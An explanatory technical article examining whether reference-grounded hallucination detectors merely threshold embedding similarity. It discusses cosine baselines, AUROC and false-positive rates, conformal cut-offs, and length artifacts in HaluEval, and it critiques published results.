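# Do learned hallucination detectors only threshold embedding similarity? How to test for a semantic-similarity confound

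## What the similarity objection says

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent text that their source material does not support, which researchers call hallucination. A reference-grounded hallucination detector is a separate program that takes a response and a reference and predicts whether the reference supports the response. The reference may be a source passage, a retrieved document or a known correct answer.

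Several detectors of this kind do well on published tests, but a recurring objection is that they may only be measuring how similar a response is to its reference. Developers usually represent texts as vectors, with related texts close together. If the hallucinated responses in a test set lie further from the reference than the supported ones, a detector can score well by measuring that distance, without checking any claim. Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, call this the "semantic-similarity confound" and test their own graph-based detector for it. The objection applies equally to any other detector that takes text vectors as input.

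### A worked example

Take an invented passage: "Builders completed the Harwick lighthouse in 1871. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902, when the keepers changed to paraffin." Someone asks what the lamp burned in 1890. Here are three possible responses:

- "In 1890 the lamp burned whale oil." The passage supports this.
- "Many seabirds nest on cliffs in spring." This is off the topic and answers nothing.
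- "In 1890 the lamp burned paraffin." One fact is wrong, and even the wrong word comes from the passage.

A working detector passes the whale-oil answer and flags the seabird and paraffin answers. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes claims that the evidence supports from those it contradicts and those it leaves undetermined. The passage contradicts the paraffin answer and leaves the seabird answer undetermined, but a detector with only two labels has to call both hallucinated.

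A claim can be true and still be unsupported. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds a completion date for the manuscript. The date may be right, but it counts as unsupported because the source does not contain it. The detector also doesn't have to be the model that wrote the response. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, run small models over answers from larger ones without using the larger models' internals.

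### Similarity, scores and cut-offs

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, the text's embedding. Its training gives nearby embeddings to texts that people use in similar ways. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

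Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the problem. Put the lighthouse passage at (3, 4), the whale-oil answer at (4, 3), the seabirds at (4, −3) and the paraffin answer at (5, 12). The cosine similarities to the passage are then 0.96 for whale oil, 0 for the seabirds and 0.97 for paraffin. A rule that flags everything below 0.5 catches the seabirds. No cut-off at all will flag the paraffin and pass the whale oil, because the wrong answer is the closer one. (The coordinates are made up; measured values for this kind of error come further on.)

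A detector gives each response a score. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods, a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. To act on the score, a user picks a cut-off and flags every response that reaches it. Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random supported one. Suppose three hallucinated responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two supported ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that supported responses tend to score higher than hallucinated ones.

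A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 can still be unusable. In this example, the cut-off has to drop to 0.3 to catch all three hallucinated responses, and the detector then also flags one of the two supported responses. Its false positive rate is therefore 50% at 100% recall, where recall is the share of hallucinated responses it catches. A cut-off of 0.6 gives no false alarms but misses one hallucination. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports false positive rates at 95% recall, and *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) reports them at 90%.

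### Three strengths of the objection

Some versions of the similarity objection make much stronger claims than others. Here, $s$ is the detector's score and $c$ is the cosine similarity between the response and the reference.

The strongest claim is that $s = g(c)$ for some strictly decreasing function $g$. The detector would then rank responses exactly as a cosine baseline (a cut-off on one cosine similarity) does. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two would have the same AUROC on every dataset. One pair of responses that the detector reliably ranks in the opposite order to the baseline would refute the claim, as would a different AUROC on the same data. Equal AUROCs would not establish it, because two rankings can make equally many mistakes on different responses. A learned detector is unlikely to satisfy the claim exactly, so refuting it shows little.

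A looser claim is that $s$ is some function of several similarities, $s = g(c_1, \dots, c_k)$, where $g$ can take any form. The Semantic Grounding Index of Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, is such a score. It divides the angle between response and question by the angle between response and context, so a value below 1 means the response is closer to the question than to the context. Neither angle alone ranks responses the same way. Refuting the claim for a given detector requires holding all the listed similarities fixed and showing that the score still changes.

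The claim that a detector computes only "some function of similarities" can be tested only if its proponent names the similarities beforehand. In $d$ dimensions, a vector's cosine similarities with $d$ linearly independent vectors determine its direction. With enough similarities allowed, the claim therefore covers anything that a detector could compute from the direction of the response's embedding, and no experiment on an embedding-based detector could count against it.

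The weakest claim is that the detector uses something besides similarity, but that this doesn't help it predict hallucinations. In symbols, $P(z=1 \mid c, s) = P(z=1 \mid c)$, where $z = 1$ for a hallucinated response. Once the similarity $c$ is known, the detector's score $s$ carries no further information about the label. For example, suppose a detector adds a small bonus to the cosine distance for every comma. Editing the commas changes its score, so the score isn't a function of similarity alone, but counting commas doesn't make it a better detector. Experiments that show a detector's score changing when its input is perturbed therefore cannot refute this claim. Refuting it requires evidence of incremental value, meaning that similarity and the detector's score together predict the label better than similarity alone on data not used in training.

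Such a gain would also rule out the stronger claims, at least for the similarities in the comparison, because a score computed only from $c$ cannot improve a prediction that already makes full use of $c$. A comparison model that allows only a linear relation between similarity and label may not make full use of $c$, so a detector that only applies a nonlinear transformation to cosine similarity can appear to improve the prediction.

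### Confound or proxy

The link between similarity and hallucination is sometimes close to an accident of the test data. Sinha built one test set by pairing documents with answers to other questions. On that set, a score that combined embedding distance with two related measures separated the classes with no false alarms. On HaluEval, a benchmark of wrong answers written by ChatGPT, embedding distance alone flagged every supported response as a hallucination at roughly the same recall. Swapping the answers had created a similarity gap that the ChatGPT-written errors did not reproduce.

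But similarity may also be a proxy that correlates with support but isn't enough to establish it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) formalize this distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. The word "Titanic" in a film review scores low on both because replacing the title doesn't change the sentiment, even if the word correlates with praise in a collection of reviews. The word "not" has high necessity because deleting it often reverses the meaning, but low sufficiency because its presence alone doesn't determine the label.

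For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Joshi and colleagues put word overlap between the two sentences in the same class as the word "not". Similarity to a reference seems closely related to word overlap. Replacing the content words of a supported response at random will usually remove both its similarity to the reference and its support, but making an unsupported response more similar need not make it supported.

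There is decent evidence that hallucinated text is less similar to its source outside artificial tests too. In machine translation, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) found that sentence similarity across languages had about twice the precision, at 90% recall, of the best earlier detector, which relied on the translation model's own probabilities. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured word overlap instead of embeddings, on answers to financial questions. The median share of an answer's word sequences that also occurred in the source was 0.338 for hallucinated answers and 0.545 for supported ones. Overlap is a fair but limited proxy, because the scores of supported answers were far more spread out (a standard deviation of 0.376 against 0.156), and a single cut-off would flag many that only paraphrased the source loosely.

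Both can be true of the same dataset, and a correlation cannot distinguish them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the feature would never change the label, and that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would change the label.

Whether similarity is a confound or a proxy also changes what counts as a fault. A good detector should ignore similarity if it is purely a confound, but if it is a proxy, even a perfect support checker's scores will correlate with it, because hallucinated responses have lower similarity on average. A correlation between a detector's score and cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of a fault by itself.

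The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that are more telling. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label. For example, if the whale-oil answer is reworded until its similarity drops, the verdict should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that flips the label. Replacing "whale oil" with "paraffin" should therefore flip the verdict, even though the similarity hardly changes.

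Even these need care, because examples built to hold one feature fixed introduce others. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model got 56.2% right on the purpose-built set and 93.6% on the set of ordinary examples. The purpose-built sentences relied on constructions, such as the passive, that were rare in the model's training data.

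### What a similarity detector misses

In practice, a similarity threshold tends to miss fluent errors that stay on topic. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took correct answers and changed only the key fact, such as "Paris" to "Madrid" for the capital of France. Across 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose encoder gave the correct and altered answers a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people language models recognise, found a similar problem with biographies. Responses that showed real recognition had a mean similarity of 0.88 to the correct text, while the others, excluding refusals, had a mean of 0.80. The two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them, because an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one.

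A detector that only measures similarity can still get a good test score. Suppose 90% of the hallucinated responses in a test are off-topic and the other 10% contain one wrong fact. If the detector ranks every off-topic response above every supported one but ranks the one-fact errors at chance, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the proportions are reversed, its AUROC falls to 0.55. A reader would probably notice the off-topic responses without a detector.

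Marín attributes the blind spot to how encoders are trained. Training places texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence frame close together, whether or not they are true, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" should have similar embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín calls this a working hypothesis but concludes that detectors built on such embeddings cannot, in principle, catch errors of this kind.

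That conclusion seems too strong. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on triplets (two correct answers and a wrong one to the same question) so that the correct answers ended up closer to each other than to the wrong one. Replacing the off-the-shelf comparison in existing methods with this encoder improved them in 120 of 126 settings. The result does not carry over directly, because their task was to estimate a model's uncertainty from several of its answers, without a reference at test time. But it suggests that the weakness lies more in general-purpose encoders than in cosine similarity. The objection that a detector only thresholds similarity is serious for off-the-shelf embeddings but much weaker for embeddings trained to register factual disagreement.

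Some signals other than cosine similarity also detect off-topic answers much better than answers with one wrong fact. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests two statistics computed from a language model's hidden states and attention. On a mix of arithmetic, history and counting questions, they reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for irrelevant answers, but only 0.57 and 0.60 for wrong numbers.

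### Which similarity

"Similarity" can refer to several different comparisons:

- Response to context. Sinha takes the highest cosine between the response and any retrieved document, and subtracts it from one.
- Response to gold answer. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, take the highest cosine with any accepted answer and treat 0.72 or more as grounded, though they use this to label data and not as a detector.
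- Response to question. This is Marín's cosine baseline, and it never involves the reference.
- Node to node. Landes and colleagues turn both texts into graphs of concepts and compare individual concepts across them.

Similarity to the question and similarity to the gold answer can rank responses differently. For example, if the gold answer is "whale oil", the response "In 1890 the lamp burned paraffin" is wrong but repeats most of the question. It will probably be more similar to the question than the bare answer "Whale oil" is, even though "Whale oil" is more similar to the gold answer.

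Even when the same two texts are compared, the relationship between similarity and hallucination can reverse between datasets. Marín's question–response cosine has an AUROC of 0.94 on HaluEval but 0.37 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where false answers tend to be closer to the question than true ones. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.38 for response–context similarity on HaluEval and calls it near-random. The paper does not state whether high or low similarity was taken to indicate hallucination. Reversing the direction would give about 0.62, a weak signal that is still far below 0.94. Chundru and Biswas also used a different encoder and pooled dialogue and summaries with the question answering that Marín used. A similarity baseline is therefore hard to interpret without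 knowing which two texts were compared, which encoder was used and whether high or low similarity was taken to indicate hallucination.

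## Cosine-distance baselines and what they score

The simplest way to test the similarity objection is to build a detector that applies one cut-off to one cosine, and run it on the same responses as the learned detector. If this baseline does about as well, the learned detector's score is no evidence that it checks support. If the baseline does much worse, that kind of similarity can't account for the score. But a baseline can also do badly because it is poorly built, and several published ones have this problem.

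### Building a fair baseline

For a detector that checks responses against a passage, the natural baseline is the cosine similarity between the response and the passage. The similarity between the response and the question is also worth reporting, because if it scores well, a detector can do well on that test set without using the passage. A baseline that compares the response with a gold answer is fair only if the detector also receives that answer.

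The choice of encoder can greatly affect a cosine baseline's score. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, asked language models for the casts of films and used two encoders to measure the cosine between each question and its answer. On answers from the larger of two Llama 2 models, the AUROC was 0.54 with SBERT, an open sentence encoder, and 0.73 with OpenAI's ada-002. If a detector takes its input vectors from a particular encoder, the baseline should use the same vectors, because the objection is that the detector merely compares them. It is also sensible to add a baseline that uses a stronger encoder.

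Long references need splitting. An encoder squeezes a whole passage into one vector, so a response that closely matches one sentence can still look distant from the passage. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) gives a common remedy. It splits both texts into sentences, finds the most similar reference sentence $c_j$ for each response sentence $a_i$, and averages over the $k$ sentences of the response:

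$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,\mathrm{Sim}(a_i, c_j)$$

Averaging can hide the sentence a detector should find. Suppose one response has three sentences with best matches of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has three loose paraphrases at 0.7 each. Both average 0.7, but only the first contains a sentence with no close match in the reference. The minimums are 0.3 and 0.7, so a careful baseline includes both the average and the minimum. Taking the maximum over reference sentences also introduces a bias, because a longer reference offers more chances of a close match by luck. Splitting text into sentences also removes context. In the lighthouse passage, "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902" doesn't mention a lighthouse on its own.

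The direction of the score and the cut-off should come from training data that resembles the test data. Yehuda and colleagues took theirs from pairs of similar and dissimilar questions on the website Quora, which gave a cut-off of 0.91 for ada-002. On the film casts, ada-002 had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for the three models that wrote the answers, so its scores ranked responses better than chance. But its balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of supported responses passed) was 0.50 for all three, which is what a detector gets if it flags everything. The 0.91 cut-off probably did flag everything, because a question and a list of actors will rarely be as similar as two wordings of one question.

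*SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024) used the multilingual encoder LaBSE to compare machine translations, definitions and paraphrases with reference texts, with a cut-off fixed at 0.5 rather than fitted. Accuracy was 71% and 66% on the competition's two tracks, against 78% on both for an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. A better cut-off might have narrowed that gap. However, the entailment model does seem to have been better, because its correlation with the annotators' labels was 0.66 and 0.69, against 0.43 and 0.46 for LaBSE, and these correlations don't depend on the cut-off.

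The baseline has to run on the same test examples as the detector, with the same labels and comparable tuning, because two papers that name HaluEval may have used different parts of it. Results for each task should appear separately, because pooling can cancel a real effect. If hallucinated responses are always closer to the reference in one task and always further away in another, and similarities cover the same range in both, the pooled AUROC is 0.5.

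### Why 0.38 is not near random

The AUROC of about 0.38 that Chundru and Biswas call near-random becomes 0.62 in reverse, because changing the sign of a score swaps every correctly ordered pair with a wrongly ordered one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(-s) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}(s)$$

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a score this far from 0.5. For a score that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC with $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ supported responses is

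$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

Their test set has 4,500 responses, half of them hallucinated, so the standard error is about 0.009. If they measured the cosine on that set, its score of 0.38 is about 14 standard errors below 0.5.

Reversing a score after seeing the test results is cheating, though usually mild. With 25 responses of each kind, a worthless score would average about 0.57 if the researcher always reported the better direction. With thousands of responses, the gain is negligible. The larger danger is that the right direction differs between datasets, as Marín's scores for HaluEval and TruthfulQA suggest. The problem isn't limited to cosines, since an entailment model was also reversed on TruthfulQA, at 0.311.

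Similarity can be informative even when its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Suppose half of the hallucinated responses are off-topic and the other half copy the reference almost word for word with one fact changed, while the supported responses have similarity scores in between. The AUROC is 0.5, but two cut-offs separate the classes perfectly. A plot of the hallucination rate against similarity would show this.

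### Published scores by pair compared

The table groups the published cosines by the texts they compare, and its last column gives other methods' results on the same data. SQuAD v2 is a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

| Texts compared | Test data | Source | AUROC | If reversed | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response and question | HaluEval, question answering | Marín | 0.941 | – | Entailment model 0.748 |
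| Response and question | TruthfulQA | Marín | 0.365 | 0.635 | Entailment model 0.311 |
| Response and question | Film casts, book authors | Yehuda and colleagues | 0.53–0.77 | – | InterrogateLLM 0.71–0.87 |
| Ratio of angles to question and context | HaluEval, question answering | Marín | 0.805 | – | Entailment model 0.748 |
| Response and context | HaluEval, three tasks pooled | Chundru and Biswas | about 0.38 | 0.62 | Fine-tuned classifier 0.977 |
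| Response and closest context sentence | HaluEval | Sinha | 0.72 | – | Entailment model 0.81 |
| Response and gold answer | SQuAD v2 | Salehmohamed and colleagues | 0.411 | 0.589 | Hidden-state probe 0.858 |

The two comparisons with the HaluEval context may agree more than they appear to. Sinha treats distance from the context as the sign of hallucination and gets 0.72. If Chundru and Biswas scored similarity without reversing it, their 0.62 shows an effect in the same direction. The remaining gap could come from splitting the context into sentences, a different encoder or a different mix of tasks. On this reading, cosine similarity to the context is a modest signal on HaluEval, and a fine-tuned classifier at 0.977 is clearly using something else.

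The 0.941 score needs the most caution because it leaves out the reference and even its direction is in doubt. In a sample of 500 HaluEval pairs, Marín found the correct answer closer to the question than the hallucinated one in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the encoder. Marín's earlier paper, *Semantic Grounding Index* (Marin, 2025), reports the opposite for 5,000 HaluEval responses, with the hallucinated ones closer to the question by 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations.

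Both papers used the question-answering part of HaluEval and shared two encoders, so at most one of the reported directions can be right for the benchmark as a whole. If the 2025 direction is right and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rule that flags responses far from the question would have an AUROC of about 0.14. The later paper also reports an oddly low mean cosine of 0.11, from one encoder, between the correct and hallucinated answers to the same question. The same encoder gave 0.72 for human-written pairs. Very short correct answers or a mistake in matching the answers might explain the low figure, and a rerun would easily settle this. Until then, the 0.941 is weak evidence that similarity solves HaluEval.

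### The SQuAD v2 comparison

Salehmohamed and colleagues trained probes on the internal vectors of Llama 2 and compared the best one with four similarity scores on 5,000 held-out responses. The probe had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.411 for the highest cosine with any gold answer and 0.422 for word overlap with the gold answers. They conclude that the similarity baselines "substantially underperform" the probes. Reversing the direction of these two scores would raise their AUROCs to 0.589 and 0.578, still far below the probe's.

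The gap is probably real, but this comparison doesn't measure it well. Unanswerable questions have no gold answers, so their maximum similarity is undefined, and the authors don't state what score they used instead. If they used zero, a correct refusal would get the same score as an invented answer, and both would be rated more likely to be hallucinated than any response with a gold answer to compare against. A large share of such questions could raise or lower the AUROC, depending on how often the model refused. Reporting results for answerable questions separately would avoid this problem.

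The comparison also favoured the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled responses, while the cosine baseline involved no fitting, not even to choose its direction. Llama 2 had the passage in its input when it wrote each response, so its internal vectors can reflect the passage, but the similarity scores used only the gold answers. A copying error also shifted some of the probe's results by one column, so the values listed as its F1 and accuracy, 0.706 and 0.664, are its precision–recall area and F1 from the main results. The AUROC is unaffected.

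A fairer baseline for this probe would be the cosine between response and passage, with the direction and cut-off chosen on the probe's own training responses. The published numbers show that the probe does not merely rank responses by similarity to the gold answer, but they don't show how much of its score a cosine with the passage could match.

### Sinha's false-alarm test

Sinha asked a more practical question: if a detector has to catch 95% of hallucinated responses, how many supported ones will it flag? To set the cut-off, the study used split conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a decision rule with a guaranteed miss rate. It starts from a calibration set of $n$ responses known to be hallucinated. Sort their scores from least to most suspicious and place the cut-off at the $k$-th lowest, where

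$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

and $\alpha$ is the miss rate that the user will tolerate. A new hallucinated response is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ gaps between and around the old scores, so it falls below the cut-off with a probability of at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$. The HaluEval calibration set had 629 responses. For a miss rate of 5%, the cut-off is therefore the 31st lowest score.

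The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, as long as new responses come from the same source as the calibration set, but a bad score causes false alarms. Sinha tested an average of three scores: the cosine distance to the closest context sentence, one minus an entailment model's probability that the context supports the response, and the share of content words with little overlap with the context.

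The average of the three scores caught 95.8% of the swapped answers, which Sinha built from the Natural Questions dataset, with no false alarms. On HaluEval it caught 94.5% of the hallucinations but also flagged every supported response. Each score alone also flagged every supported response, as did a weighted combination fitted to 200 examples.

Another version of the paper adds two datasets. The false positive rate was 88% on RAGTruth, which contains errors that several models made while working from documents, and 50% on WikiBio, a set of biographies by GPT-3. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 supported responses and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. About 92% of the WikiBio responses are hallucinated, so the 50% figure is probably based on very few supported responses.

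#### How a fair AUROC coexists with 100% false alarms

The entailment model had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval but still flagged every supported response at 95% recall. As an extreme example of how this can happen, suppose a detector scores 100 hallucinated and 100 supported responses. It rates 80 of the hallucinated responses as more suspicious than every supported one, and the other 20 as less suspicious than every supported one. Its AUROC is 0.80. To catch 95 hallucinated responses, the cut-off must be low enough to include 15 of those 20, so it also flags all the supported responses, and the false positive rate is 100%. The same thing happens whenever more than 5% of the hallucinated responses rank below all the supported ones, so even a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can have a 100% false positive rate at 95% recall.

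Sinha's entailment scores look similar. Supported responses had a mean entailment probability of 0.93. Hallucinated responses had a mean of 0.42 but varied very widely, with many close to zero and a minority close to one. Catching 95% of the hallucinated responses required flagging everything with a probability below about 0.999, which included nearly all the supported responses.

The embedding distance's high false positive rate is less surprising given its AUROC of 0.72. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.72 would imply a false positive rate of about 79% at 95% recall, and an AUROC of 0.81 would imply about 66%. Much of the failure is therefore expected from a mediocre ranking at such a high recall, and the rest comes from the unusual minority of hallucinated responses.

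#### How far the conclusions hold

Sinha misleadingly presents HaluEval as a set of real hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic swapped answers. ChatGPT was instructed to write the HaluEval errors, so although they are harder to detect than swapped answers, they are not mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. RAGTruth is better evidence, and the 88% result on it is already poor. Sinha also claims that training on human preferences makes errors more plausible, but no experiment in the paper compares a model before and after such training, so this remains a guess.

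The most quoted contrast is between the embeddings' 100% false positive rate and the 7% rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that Sinha used as a judge. The judge answered with a single word, so it had no cut-off to adjust, and its 7% came at a recall of 67%. The gap would be much smaller at equal recall. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a score with the entailment model's AUROC would have a false positive rate of about 21% at 67% recall, three times the judge's rate.

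The two versions disagree on how good the judge was. The one dated 18 December 2025 lists the judge's 7% false-positive rate under 95% recall and gives it an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91. With a recall of 67%, F1 can't exceed 0.80 even if there are no false alarms. The versions also list different costs for the judge, $15 and $0.10 per thousand responses, which matters for the claim that reliable checking is expensive. The version with the extra datasets states that false positives stay above 90% on real hallucinations at any operating point, a few sentences after reporting 88% and 50%.

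The December text is also inconsistent about the direction of the scores. It defines high scores as suspicious, but its decision rule flags scores below the cut-off, which is right for an entailment probability but wrong for a cosine distance. If the code applied the wrong direction to HaluEval, even a good score would have produced very high false positive rates. The clean result on Natural Questions suggests that the direction was right there, and the detailed entailment figures look consistent. The text doesn't establish whether the direction was right for the embedding distance alone.

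I still expect a rerun to confirm the main finding that, on HaluEval and RAGTruth, embedding distance can't catch nearly all hallucinated responses without flagging most supported ones. So a detector that catches 95% of the errors on these datasets with few false alarms is doing more than thresholding the distance to the reference, although on HaluEval it might be using a cue as simple as answer length.

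### Where similarity does well

Similarity has better results to its name than a bare cosine against the reference. The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI), the ratio of the response's angles to question and context, leads to a prediction. Angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, so for a question $q$, context $c$ and response $r$,

$$\left|\frac{\theta(q,c)}{\theta(r,c)}-1\right| \le \mathrm{SGI} \le \frac{\theta(q,c)}{\theta(r,c)}+1$$

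If the response is 60° from the context and the question is only 6° from the context, the index must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, whatever the response contains. If the question is also 60° from the context, the index can lie anywhere from 0 to 2. The index should therefore work better when the question and context are far apart. Marin confirmed this on HaluEval, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 in the third of cases with the smallest question-context angle to 0.83 in the third with the largest. The overall AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 across five encoders.

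It is less clear that the index measures grounding. With every encoder, the angle to the question alone separated the classes better (by 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations) than the ratio did (0.92 to 1.28). The angle to the context alone separated them by 0.38 to 0.45. The index is also a poor guide to which responses are safe, because about 65% of the responses in the tenth with the best grounding scores were hallucinated.

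Marín's later Directional Grounding Index does not use the context. It measures how closely the vector from the question to the response aligns with the average such vector for known supported responses. On ExpertQA, a set of claims that specialists checked, its AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for an entailment model. An embedding comparison can therefore catch errors that an off-the-shelf entailment model misses. However, the learned direction transfers poorly between subject areas. On benchmarks with model-written errors, AUROCs were 0.76 to 0.99 when the direction came from the same subject area and 0.50 when it came from a different one.

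*Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) describes a detector based on distances between responses. The researchers asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events that only Llama 3's training data covered, and treated Llama 2's answers as hallucinated and Llama 3's as correct. The detector reduces each response to keywords, embeds them, and checks whether the response's distances to known responses look more like those within the hallucinated group or those within the correct group. Its accuracy was 66% for one of 210 combinations of settings. Since each class came from a different model, the detector may have learned to tell Llama 2's wording from Llama 3's, so the result is weak evidence about hallucination.

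Cosine similarity works better when the compared texts are more informative. Yehuda and colleagues had language models reconstruct the question from the answer, five times per model, and then measured the cosine between the original question and the reconstructions. For the film casts, a combination of three models reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87, against 0.71 to 0.77 for the direct cosine with the same encoder. The method still applies a cut-off to a cosine, but the language models first turn a wrong answer into a noticeably different question. This fails when the error is small, because the models still reconstruct a question about the right film from a cast list with one false name.

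The strongest recent case comes from Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*. Their method samples ten answers to a question and measures how much they disagree, on the assumption that a model which doesn't know the answer will give varying ones. Earlier methods used an entailment model to compare the answers. EGKE uses the distance between their embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$, and gives each pair the weight

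$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|e_i-e_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weights form a network, and the method computes an entropy from it. With ten answers and the paper's settings, the entropy is about 1.3 when all the answers are identical and 2.3 when none are alike.

EGKE had a mean AUROC of 0.793 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that groups answers by mutual entailment, averaged 0.792 on the same 30. The method most similar to EGKE, which differs only in using entailment to build the network, averaged 0.77, and EGKE scored higher in 24 of the 30. An embedding comparison can therefore replace an entailment model in this task without reducing accuracy.

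The results depend heavily on the bandwidth $\sigma$. Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.91 for answers such as "Paris" and "Madrid". For embeddings of length one, a pair with that cosine gets a weight of 0.83 if $\sigma$ is 0.7 and about 0.0001 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. With the smaller bandwidth, answers count as alike only when they are nearly identical, which partly makes up for an encoder that places different facts close together. Sankalpana and colleagues chose 0.1 after trying seven values on the same datasets they report results for. At 0.2 the mean falls to 0.77, below that of semantic entropy. A bandwidth of 0.1 was best for all six language models, which is reassuring, but a test on new data would be better.

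EGKE also compares answers only with each other, so its success doesn't show that closeness to a reference indicates support. It did worse than semantic entropy for all six models on arithmetic word problems, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single digit.

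## Baselines that never see the reference, and labels made from similarity

A learned detector can score far above every cosine baseline without comparing the answer to the reference or any other text. Suppose the supported answers in a test set are all two words long and the hallucinated ones are all full sentences. Counting words then gives an AUROC of 1.0, and a detector trained on similar data will probably learn to count words.

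A similarity test also needs an answer-only baseline, which uses the response, or just its length, without the reference. The detector has to clearly outperform both this baseline and the cosine baseline. The labels need checking too, because some researchers label responses as hallucinated based on their similarity to a gold answer.

### Origins in natural language inference

The answer-only check comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common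 label. The workers' habits had left clues to the label. They often used words like "nobody" or "never" in contradictions, and their neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because they added details that the premise didn't mention. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that using the hypothesis alone significantly beat guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets.

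*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on hypotheses written by language models, and the classifiers again scored well without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may contain similar clues to the label. Any hallucination benchmark with model-written errors could contain such clues too, which would let a detector score well without the reference.

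### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, which has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. For question answering, they took questions, background passages and correct answers from the HotpotQA dataset, gave all three to ChatGPT, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. The instructions described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't support.

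ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, one from a single long instruction and one from instructions given in stages. Li and colleagues then had ChatGPT choose the more plausible one. This step could not remove a difference in length or style between right and wrong answers, because ChatGPT had written both candidates.

The instructions also let a wrong answer have "about 5 more words" than the right one, so a two-word name can be paired with a seven-word sentence. ChatGPT seems to have often exceeded this limit. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a study of detectors that read a language model's internal states, found that HaluEval's correct answers were on average 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its wrong ones. A rule that always picks the shorter of the two answers was right 95.9% of the time. A classifier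 given only which words an answer contained had an AUROC of 0.966. The study excluded HaluEval for these reasons, along with the trivia dataset TriviaQA, where the shortest-answer rule was right 88.8% of the time.

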